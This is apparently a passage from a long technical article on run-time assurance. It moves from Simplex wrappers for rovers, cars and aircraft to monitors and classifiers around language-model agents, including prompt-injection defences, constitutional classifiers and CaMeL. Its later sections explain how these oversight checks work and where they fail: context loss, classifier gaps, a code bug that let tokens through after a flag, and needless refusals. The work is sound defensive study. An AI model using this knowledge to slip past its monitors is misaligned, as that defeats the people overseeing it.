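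Suppose the rover is 0.47 m from an obstacle at full speed, and the network proposes to keep going. One cycle later the rover would be 0.39 m away, which is less than the required 0.41 m, so the monitor rejects the proposal. The fallback controller brakes instead and stops the rover in 0.2 m, leaving a gap of 0.27 m.

The safety argument covers one cycle at a time. If the rover starts in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts an action, the next state is also recoverable. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback controller takes over from the current recoverable state. The argument does not depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without verifying the wrapper again, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

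The system also needs a rule for switching back. In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller stayed in charge until somebody re-enabled the other controller by hand. The rover returns to its network once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. That is well beyond the 0.41 m that triggers a switch at full speed, so the rover does not flip rapidly between controllers. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues use a waiting period instead. Their model racing car returns to its learned controller only after that controller has proposed safe actions for 25 cycles in a row, or 1.25 seconds.

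### Switching, filtering and blending

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the learned controller's action that keeps the system recoverable, instead of handing control to another controller. Suppose the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the car would stay recoverable only at 0.5 m/s² or less. A Simplex monitor would reject the proposal and let the fallback controller brake, whereas a filter would reduce the acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

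A filter usually finds the closest safe action by solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the filter's main weakness for systems with deadlines. The problem is easy to solve when the controls affect the motion proportionally. In other cases, it is hard to guarantee how long the calculation will take, and sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints.

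They also criticise filters for chattering, in which the commands jump back and forth as the system moves along the edge of the safe region. Hobbs and colleagues instead associate chattering with switching, which can wear out a vehicle's actuators or jolt its passengers, and present filters as the smoother alternative. Either method can chatter if the system hovers at a boundary where its response changes. A gap between the two switching thresholds, like the rover's, is a simple remedy.

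A blending architecture mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback controller more weight as danger approaches. The transition is smooth, but the blend is difficult to prove safe because the commands can cancel out. If one controller swerves left around a tree and the other swerves right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into the tree.

Switching helps a wrapper stay inspectable and respond on time, because the monitor only has to test whether a state is in a known region. But the response is cruder, since switching abandons the learned controller's plan even when a small correction would be enough.

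### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Engineers call this family of methods run-time assurance. One example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has been in service on American F-16 fighters since autumn 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, flying nearby, ordered a recovery over the radio three times. As the third call went out, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

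Auto GCAS detects when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and performs one fixed manoeuvre, without judging whether the pilot is flying well. It needs to act late because fighter pilots dive steeply on purpose and would not tolerate a system that pulled up every time. The rescue is good evidence that a simple monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can work outside the laboratory, but a single event can't establish how often the system fails or intervenes needlessly. A learned controller might also reach the safety limit far more often than a trained pilot does.

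In civil aviation, a failure that could be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights alone could not show that a learned controller meets this requirement. Run-time assurance moves most of the burden of proof to the monitor and the fallback controller. ASTM International's standard practice F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, sets out how to use run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of an aircraft system that contains complex functions. A manufacturer that follows it can present this as evidence to an aviation authority, which still decides whether to approve the aircraft.

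### Retraining the learned controller

A wrapper can also collect information about the learned controller's mistakes. In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues retrained the network while the fallback controller was in control. The network kept proposing actions, and the system simulated their effects instead of carrying them out. It gave a large penalty to actions that would have left the recoverable region.

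The rover made 10,000 simulated trips, and the fallback controller took over in 456 of them. This provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its wrapper from 1,000 starting points and stopped each trip at the first action that would have triggered a switch to the fallback.

| Outcome of 1,000 trips | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
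|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong, helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the figures measure how well the network learned one field.

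The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the pump cannot take insulin back. A fallback controller can only turn the pump off, so it has to act before the level falls. The team deliberately undertrained the first network. Tested alone, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and after 61 retraining updates it did so in none. The poor starting network left a lot of room for improvement. The wrapper also protects only against low blood sugar, since turning off the pump cannot lower high levels.

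A wrapper can prevent the network it protects from learning to avoid mistakes. Phan and colleagues showed this with two versions of training for networks that balance a pole. In the first, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable action, the system substituted the fallback controller's action and trained the network on that action, so training never included the consequences of the network's own errors. In the second, the system penalised the network for the bad proposal and ended the attempt safely. When tested without the wrapper, networks from the first version failed in all 1,000 runs, while those from the second never failed.

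### Working without a verified fallback

Neural Simplex still needs a fallback controller that somebody has proved safe, and for complicated machines such a proof may be out of reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking individual plans while the system runs. In each cycle:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
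2. The fallback controller produces a complete plan that begins with that action and ends somewhere the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the plan from start to finish.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and the system carries out the first action. If it is unsafe, the system takes the next step of the plan it stored earlier.

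The system therefore always holds a plan that has passed the check, as long as it starts with one. Both controllers can be wrong, and the check can run late, without causing an accident. If the monitor runs out of time, the system follows the stored plan. This reduces performance somewhat but is safe as long as the stored plan still fits the situation, which it may not if, for example, a child has run into the road since the last successful check.

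In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7. In another, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. Their fallback controller was a set of neural networks compressed from the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The table had taken up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers of ACAS Xu had planned mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, staying at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

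It is less certain that the method would be fast enough for 15 real aircraft. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If a plan covers one minute and a single processor simulates the aircraft one after another, checking the plan takes 15 × 60 / 55, or about 16 seconds. Fifteen processors in parallel could do it in just over one second. The check is simple in principle, but the computation grows with the number of aircraft and the length of the plan.

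### How delay becomes distance

The rover's rule assumes that the brakes come on as soon as they are needed. Any delay in the wrapper uses up distance. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed v when a danger arises, and its brakes can slow it at a constant rate a. During the delay, it covers v × delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which covers v²/(2a). In total:

distance needed = v²/(2a) + v × delay

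A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. A 50-millisecond delay before braking adds 1 m, and a 1.2-second delay adds 24 m, which nearly doubles the stopping distance.

The delay in this formula has to be the longest possible one. Suppose a check takes 50 milliseconds in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1.2 seconds in the other. The average is about 51 milliseconds. If the wrapper reserved 26 m based on that average, then in the slow case the car would have only 2 m left when it began to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 19 m/s. To prevent this, the wrapper has to reserve 49 m every time, even when the check is fast. If the car's sensors have a range of only 26 m, it must slow down to about 13 m/s. A rare delay thus limits the car's speed all the time, which is the strongest reason to prefer a wrapper with predictable timing.

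The check itself is only part of the delay. If the monitor runs every 50 milliseconds, a danger that arises just after one check goes undetected for almost 50 milliseconds, and the brakes also take time to respond. The formula also assumes that the car's speed stays constant during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating the car at 3 m/s² during a delay of 1.2 seconds, the stopping distance rises from 49 m to 61 m.

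A slow learned controller does not have to add to this distance, because the monitor can treat a proposal that has not arrived by the end of the cycle as rejected. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot delay the monitor.

### From measured times to a guaranteed limit

The checks in recent systems usually take far less than 1.2 seconds. Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a path along a pavement. They compute the recoverable regions in advance, so in each 50-millisecond cycle the monitor only has to predict the robot's next position and look it up. In tests on circular tracks, they timed 81,749 checks, or about 68 minutes of driving. The average check took 0.0281 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the cycle. The slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times the average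 and 8% of the cycle.

A car at 20 m/s would travel only 8 cm in 4.13 milliseconds, but the next check might take longer. If the checks were independent, these measurements would let an engineer conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 check in 27,000 takes more than 4.13 milliseconds. At 20 checks per second, that could still mean one such slow check every 23 minutes, and the measurements put no limit on how long it would take. The checks aren't really independent either, since other programs and the state of the caches can slow several in a row. Jäger and colleagues describe their timing results as preliminary and call for a formal analysis of the gap between average and worst case.

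Measurement can establish a true worst case if somebody first proves that the tests cover every possibility. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) does this for model-predictive controllers, which are widely used. A model-predictive controller calculates the best sequence of actions for the next several steps, carries out the first and then repeats the calculation. It has to respect limits such as the maximum force of a motor. The solver studied in the paper finds which of these limits the best plan reaches. It starts with a guess and adds or removes one limit each round until the plan is optimal. The number of rounds depends on the situation, so the running time varies.

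There are infinitely many possible situations, but the solver can go through only a finite number of sequences of guesses. An algorithm divides the situations into regions, so that every situation in a region leads to the same sequence. Within a region, the processor carries out the same instructions and reads the same memory addresses, and only the numbers differ. The running time is therefore also the same, so timing one example from each region is enough.

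Arnström and colleagues applied the method to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The algorithm took 14 seconds to find 89,149 regions, and the microcontroller took about ten minutes to solve one problem from each. The slowest problem needed 136,809 clock cycles, which is the exact worst case. They also timed a million random problems, and each took the time predicted for its region. Testing 89,149 random problems would not have been a substitute for testing one from each region, because eight quantities describe each situation and that many points amount to only about four values per quantity.

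For the same program, the commercial analysis tool aiT calculated a bound of 5.7 million cycles, about 40 times the true worst case. If a controller's true worst case were 30 milliseconds, the same ratio would give a bound of 1.2 seconds, and a car moving at 20 m/s would have to allow 24 m of travel while the controller runs, instead of 0.6 m.

The exact result holds only if nothing interrupts the program, the processor starts from a known state, and the programmers write the solver so that the numbers never affect which instructions run within a round. The method also works only for this family of solvers, and the number of regions grows quickly, reaching 1.5 million when the controller planned 14 steps ahead instead of 10. A monitor like Jäger and colleagues' has a simpler job than this solver, so a similar analysis should be feasible, but their robot would need either a way to stop other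 programs from interrupting the monitor or a separate allowance for interruptions.

### Needless interventions

A wrapper that always responds on time can still intervene too often. The performance lost to unnecessary interventions is called its conservatism. Conservatism depends mainly on how much of the true recoverable region the engineers can prove safe, because the monitor has to treat every other state as dangerous.

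Proofs tend to cover too little for two reasons. The first is that they rely on approximation. To show that the fallback controller works from a whole set of states, a program calculates where those states could lead and encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a box. If the set turns as it moves, the box has to grow. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box with sides 1.41 times as long, and if each new box is turned and enclosed in the same way, the sides are 32 times as long after ten turns. Long before then, the box overlaps an obstacle that the vehicle would never have reached, and the proof fails. Dividing the starting states into smaller sets reduces the error but takes longer.

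The other reason is that a single region has to be valid in all conditions. For a path-following robot, the region would have to allow for the sharpest bend in either direction, even on a straight stretch. Jäger and colleagues therefore calculate a separate region for each range of curvature. The monitor uses only the regions for the bends just ahead and accepts a state if it lies in all of them. Preparing one fallback controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but the robot only has to look up the results while driving.

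They also gave the robot two fallback controllers, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that returns to the path sooner. In simulation, they tested each fallback controller alone and both together, with 1,000 runs for each setup, and made the main controller steer in the wrong direction for three seconds. When the monitor switched to a fallback controller, the robot was on average 0.406 m from the path with only the slow one, 0.392 m with only the fast one, and 0.439 m with both. Having both let the robot stray 8 to 12% further before the monitor switched, and it still never went more than 1 m from the path.

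Another way to reduce conservatism is to extend the proof while the system runs. Maderbacher and colleagues tested this with a simulated racing car on two Formula One tracks. When the learned or otherwise unverified controller is about to enter a state outside the proved region, the system tries to prove that the fallback controller could recover from there. If it succeeds, it permanently adds the state and its surroundings to the region, so the monitor does not intervene there on later laps. Early laps required many proofs, but later laps required only about 40 each.

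The designers must choose how large an area each proof should cover. The table shows results for 15,000 cycles, or seven and a half laps, starting with no proved region.

| Size of the area in each proof | Successful extensions | Times the fallback controller took over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

A larger area saves work when the proof succeeds, but it is more likely to include a state from which the car cannot recover. The proof then fails for the whole area, and the monitor intervenes even if the car could recover from its actual state. Going from the smallest area to the largest more than doubled the interventions and cut the number of successful proofs by almost three-quarters.

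Testing whether a state was already in the region took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and a new proof took up to a second. A car at 20 m/s can travel 20 m in that time, so it cannot safely wait for the proof. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest letting the fallback controller take over while the proof runs in the background, and using the result the next time. Each gap in the proof then causes one needless intervention instead of one on every lap.

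Musau and colleagues fix the time for the calculation and let its precision vary. Their program first encloses the car's possible future positions in a few large boxes, then refines them until time runs out. Whenever it stops, the boxes contain every position the car could reach under the model. On a slow or busy processor, the boxes are larger and the monitor intervenes more often, but the calculation always finishes on time.

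*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies run-time checking to learned safety proofs. A neural certificate is a network that gives each state a score, and a positive score is supposed to mean that the state is safe. Checking this for all states can take too long, and for one medium-sized network a verification program had not finished after two hours. The paper's monitor checks only the states that the system could reach soon. In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, it found problems with that network in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. But the guarantee holds only if every check finishes within its interval, and the paper reports no worst-case time.

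When Mehmood and colleagues' four aircraft followed the collision-avoidance networks directly, they stayed at least 5,342 feet apart. With Black-Box Simplex's run-time checks, the minimum was 1,600 feet, only 100 more than required, and the aircraft kept much closer to their intended straight paths. But at 807 feet per second, an aircraft covers those 100 feet in about an eighth of a second. The networks' wider separation would have left room for a late command or an error in the model.

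| System | Work in advance | Time for a check | Measure of conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues, delivery robot | About 100 minutes per fallback controller | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at most | Mean distance from the path at a switch: 0.44 m with two fallback controllers, 0.39 or 0.41 m with one |
| Maderbacher and colleagues, racing car | About 20 minutes, or none | About 10 ms, or up to 1 s with a new proof | 123 to 268 interventions in 15,000 cycles |
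| Mehmood and colleagues, robots and aircraft | None | 1.5 to 2 ms for seven robots | Minimum distance of four aircraft: 1,600 feet instead of 5,342 |

The systems ran on different computers and solved different problems, so their times are not directly comparable, but the general pattern is clear enough. Doing work in advance makes the check fast and its timing easier to bound. Doing it at run time allows the learned controller more freedom but makes the delay longer or harder to predict.

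### Errors in the model and the sensors

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the machine. In Jäger and colleagues' first simulation, the robot behaved exactly as the model predicted, and a monitor that looked one cycle ahead kept it within 1 m of the path. The real robot has wheels that slip and motors that take time to respond. When its monitor looked one cycle ahead, it strayed by 5 to 11 m. It stayed within the limit in every arrangement only when the monitor looked 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, ahead.

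With a margin of ten cycles, the robot was safe with either fallback controller alone, but it broke the limit three times with both. Using both had reduced conservatism in simulation, but it needed a larger margin in reality. The 15-cycle margin came from trial and error, and there was no proof that it would be enough on wet pavement or with a heavier parcel. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that the proof covers them.

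A neural network trained on recordings of a human driver also drove the robot along an urban test track. With the monitor looking 12 cycles ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in three runs, and the fallback controllers took over about once per run. That is encouraging, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

The monitor also needs the positions of objects around the vehicle. The rover has sensors that measure distances directly, and Musau and colleagues assume that the car's surroundings are known in advance. A vehicle in traffic often depends on another neural network to recognise what its cameras see. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. In this research agenda, the models help describe the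 scene but do not control the machine directly. Each description comes with a measure of its uncertainty and can be "unknown". A monitor could then treat an unknown object as an obstacle, though this would cause more needless stops. This does not help if the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty. If it fails to report a pedestrian, the monitor calculates the braking distance to the next car instead and lets the learned controller keep driving.

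## Fixed rules and learned checks around language-model agents

A monitor on a vehicle fails if its input omits a pedestrian, but a monitor around a language-model agent can read the agent's whole action before it happens. The agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured requests to another program, such as one that sends an email, runs a command or pays an invoice. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software receives it and runs the tool, so a wrapper can sit between the two. It is much harder for the wrapper to judge whether the action is a good idea.

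### From a proposed call to an executed one

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. Any order of €50,000 or more needs a manager's approval within 600 seconds. Suppose the agent proposes an order for €62,000. Combining this rule with some steps from Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026), a wrapper could handle the order as follows:

1. It splits the request into the name of the tool and its arguments. If the tool does not exist or the amount is not a number, it refuses.
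2. It rewrites the request in a standard form. Two requests that list the same fields in a different order, or differ only in an empty field, become identical.
3. It looks up the rules for the purchase-order tool and compares 62,000 with 50,000.
4. It allows an order below the threshold and refuses one that another rule forbids. This order is above the threshold, so the wrapper holds it and asks a manager. If the manager changes the order, the wrapper checks the new version too. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, it refuses.
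5. Once the order has approval, the wrapper issues a signed permit for that exact request. The tool rejects any request that arrives without a matching permit.

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. It must check every protected action, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse. The last requirement is close to what makes a wrapper inspectable.

A company could instead write the rule into the model's instructions. Besanson considers this the weakest of four places to put a rule. The others, from weaker to stronger, are the program that runs the agent, the tool itself, and a separate system that the agent cannot change. A written instruction works only if the model follows it, and sometimes the model never receives it. When a long task no longer fits in the model's context, the agent's software shortens or summarises older text, which may include the rule. Santos-Grueiro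 (2026) tested this on five simulated agent set-ups in *Ghost in the Context*. Every rule survived while all the text fitted. When there was too much text, cutting off the oldest part or keeping a running summary failed to preserve the rules in 7 of 10 moderate cases and all 10 severe ones. In a separate test, the models proposed no unsafe actions in 90 trials, so a missing rule does not necessarily lead to harm. But a rule in the wrapper still applies when it is missing from the model's context.

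### Which delays have a limit

Besanson adds up the time for one step of an agent:

step time = model + check before the action + tool + monitoring during it + check afterwards

He estimates that a strong model takes tens of seconds, a tool a fraction of a second to several seconds, and a simple check microseconds to a few milliseconds. A designer can bound the time the checks take, because comparing an amount with a threshold takes a fixed number of operations and looking through 256 rules takes at most 256 comparisons. Parsing takes longer for longer requests, so the wrapper also needs a maximum request length.

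A fast check doesn't limit how long the model takes, which varies, or how long the tool takes. The wrapper can stop waiting for a slow tool, but it may then have no record of whether the payment went through. If the agent tries again, the company could pay twice. Faramesh prevents this by detecting when two requests have the same standard form. Fatmi sent it a million copies of one request from 64 parallel processes, and it never executed the action twice.

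### The cost of a fixed rule

Three prototypes from 2026 give an idea of how long fixed checks take. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Check | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam, permission rules | 0.005 to 0.015 (mean) | up to 0.018 (P99) |
| Sidik and colleagues, tool monitor when the call succeeds | 0.109 (mean) | 0.228 (P99) |
| Sidik and colleagues, filter for private data | 0.241 (mean) | 0.352 (P99) |
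| Fatmi, complete decision with a permanent record | 2.24 (median) | 9.61 (P95) |

The fastest is in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). One component decides whether an action is allowed, and four others enforce the decision on the network, user identities, devices and data. The deciding component follows the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, and permits only what every member may do. If a manager who may read and pay invoices delegates only the reading to an agent, the agent cannot pay them.

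Tallam timed 20,000 decisions against a policy with 32 clauses. The agent and the four enforcing components were simulated in software, so the times cover only the decision. Decisions averaged 11.0 microseconds for a chain of one member and 4.9 for a chain of four. A longer chain should require more work, so at this scale other factors probably affect the timing more than the rule itself does.

Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed the checks in a system that splits an overloaded agent into several specialised ones. One check is a filter that searches text for patterns such as passwords and bank account numbers before a model sees it. Another is a monitor that can ask the model to repair a failed tool call. They ran each check 10,000 times in a single-threaded loop, with a stand-in for the language model. Repairs using the stand-in took 0.256 milliseconds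 on average. A real model would take far longer, so the claim that these checks add less than half a millisecond at the 99th percentile applies only to their fixed parts.

Fatmi's figures include more of the work a company would need. His program rewrites the request, evaluates 256 policies and stores a record of the decision. It ran on one Apple M1 workstation, and storing the record took about a third as long as the median decision.

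These figures are averages and percentiles, so none of them establishes a worst case. Still, even 9.61 milliseconds is less than a thousandth of a ten-second model call. To guarantee a limit, a system can use a timer and refuse the action whenever the check is late. Fatmi tested this kind of default with 200 timeouts and forced shutdowns, and his system refused or postponed the action every time.

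### Sending only the doubtful cases to a model

Fixed rules work poorly when the same action is right in one context and wrong in another. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number that nobody has used before. The number may belong to a new supplier, or someone may have planted an instruction in the file to redirect the payment. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

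Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, and their co-authors divide the checking into three layers. They record where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an incoming email, and use this record as follows:

1. A classifier, a small trained program that sorts cases into categories, estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It uses 17 measurements, including the order of recent actions and the sources of the values. Below 0.33 the system allows the action, and from 0.66 it blocks it. Anything in between goes to the second layer.
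2. A list of values from earlier legitimate runs settles some of the remaining cases. If the agent is paying a known account and the number came from a trusted source, the system allows the payment.
3. A language model judges what is left by comparing the action with the user's request and a short extract from the source of the value.

In the example, neither of the first two layers lets the new account number through, so the judge has to decide. If the file is an ordinary bill, the judge should allow the payment because the user asked for it.

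The first two layers together take less than 10 milliseconds per run. The judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on two graphics processors, takes 1.2 seconds per call on average. An average run contains two actions that need checking, so sending them all to the judge would add 2.4 seconds per run. Only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, and Sequeira and Iqbal report an average delay of 0.073 seconds per run.

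Hardly any single run has a delay near that average. If every run had exactly two actions, and each independently had a 3.1% chance of reaching the judge, the delays would look like this:

| Actions sent to the judge | Share of runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | under 0.01 s |
| One | 6.0% | about 1.2 s |
| Both | 0.1% | about 2.4 s |

The 95th percentile is about 1.2 seconds, 16 times the average. In the worst case, both actions pass through the first two layers and then go to the judge, which takes slightly longer than using the judge alone. The 1.2 seconds is itself an average, so a long answer or a busy server could push the delay well past 2.4 seconds. The layers save a lot of computing and spare most users the wait, but a deadline must still allow for the slowest case, just as a car must reserve braking distance for its slowest check.

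The average also depends on the kind of work. The judge handled 1.0% of decisions for the banking agent but 15.0% for the shopping agent, whose legitimate actions often use values from web pages. At that rate, 28% of runs would wait for the judge at least once. If a company planned its servers around the 3.1% figure, the judge could be overloaded when users gave its agents unfamiliar tasks.

### What the first layer contributes

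The low share of doubtful cases depends on the trained classifier. Sequeira and Iqbal also built a first layer from eleven hand-written tests, such as checking whether each sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. A program searched recorded runs for combinations of test results that occurred only in legitimate or only in malicious actions. Sequeira and Iqbal compared both versions, and the judge alone, on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents.

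| Checks | Decisions that reach the judge | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained first layer | 3.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Hand-written first layer | 31.0% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Judge alone | 100% | 98.0% | 95.4% |

With the hand-written tests, the judge has ten times as much work, and its average delay rises to about 0.31 × 2.4 = 0.74 seconds per run. The system also blocks about one legitimate run in nine, compared with one in 28 for the trained version. On its own, the judge allows the most legitimate runs, but only with a carefully written prompt. With a simpler prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks.

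The hand-written version did better on unfamiliar work. When Sequeira and Iqbal tested both versions on two existing sets of tasks without retraining them, the trained version allowed 64.4% of legitimate runs, down 32 percentage points, and the hand-written version allowed 79.1%, down 10 points. In many of these tasks, the user leaves every important detail to a file or a message, which was rare in the training data. A classifier trained on a company's past work may therefore block much of its legitimate work when the tasks change.

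Both versions also rely on the agent's model to report where it found each value. The system compares these reports with the original text when it can, but Sequeira and Iqbal accept that some dependence on the model remains. The fixed checks are therefore less independent of the model than they appear.

### Learned checks with a fixed amount of work

A trained classifier can take a predictable amount of time even if nobody can explain all its decisions. Agent-Sentry's classifier consists of 100 decision trees, each of which needs at most four comparisons to reach a result. Once the 17 measurements are ready, the classifier needs no more than 400 comparisons and 100 additions, so an engineer could calculate a tight time bound for it on a simple processor. A person could also read all the trees, which have at most 1,600 end points in total. But the verdict depends on the sum of 100 results,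 and reading the trees would not tell anyone whether that sum is right for an action no one has seen before. The classifier resembles the very large lookup table in its timing and in how well people can inspect it.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are learned checks that screen text, rather than tool calls, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution". A language model used the list to produce training examples, and the team trained smaller models on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another rescores the answer after every token and stops it if the score gets too high. Anyone can learn from the list what the classifiers are supposed to do, but not what they will do with a particular text.

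The simple code around a classifier can fail even when the classifier works. In one test, a programming error in that code let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The original system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the system in three steps so that it needed much less computation.

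First, they replaced the separate prompt classifier with one that reads the prompt and the answer together. This caught more, but used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the larger one. The average is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. A suspicious exchange takes 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 units, a third more than if it had gone straight to the larger classifier. As in Agent-Sentry, adding the first check lowers the average and raises the maximum a little.

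Finally, they used a linear probe as the first stage. A language model calculates thousands of internal values while generating each token. The probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds the results into a score. Because the values already exist, the probe adds very little work, and the amount is the same for every token. To avoid reacting to a single odd word, they trained the probe on scores averaged over several neighbouring tokens. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier.

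The complete system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the single combined classifier did. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of about 1%, which fits the other figures (23.7% × 1.5 / 40 is 0.9%). In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so it would have stopped an even smaller share of harmless exchanges.

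These percentages measure computation, not delay, and neither paper gives a maximum time for a check. They also cover only one group of dangerous topics. Checks for computer misuse are more likely to interfere with everyday programming. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to Anthropic's September 2026 comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on the same trained model. Fable, which has stricter safeguards against cyberattacks, scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and lost those points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. With an earlier version, Fable 5, a classifier had passed some of the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8. This is similar to switching to a fallback controller, since users still get an answer, but from a different model.

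Another option is to check afterwards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The model has already processed the text, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a few more tokens. With this method, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The user can read the response without waiting for the assessment, but the assessment comes too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent. At a 1% error rate, a million harmless conversations would also produce 10,000 false alarms, which is tolerable if people review the flagged conversations in order of priority but high for a system that blocks actions.

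### Rules about where data may go

CaMeL, a design for protecting agents against prompt injection, applies fixed rules to the flow of data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. The second reads emails, files and web pages but cannot call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies a security policy before every tool call.

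Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to a colleague. The plan takes the colleague's address from the user's contacts and the notes from a file. An instruction in the notes to send them to somebody else has no effect on the plan, whether or not anyone recognises it as malicious, because the model that wrote the plan never read the notes.

These defenses make agents somewhat less useful, but estimates of how much differ widely. Tallam cites results on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking and travel, where an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Sequeira and Iqbal tested CaMeL on AgentDojo together with AgentDyn, a newer set with more open-ended tasks. They also tested Progent, which limits tool calls with written permission rules.

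| System | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.60 s |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.26 s |
| Agent-Sentry, trained first layer | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.30 s |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-written first layer | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.46 s |

CaMeL blocked nearly every attack but prevented more than two-thirds of the legitimate work. The new tasks probably explain much of the difference from the 77%, because the right next step in an open-ended task often depends on what the agent has just found, and CaMeL writes its plan beforehand. Sequeira and Iqbal report that the AgentDyn study had already found that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks.

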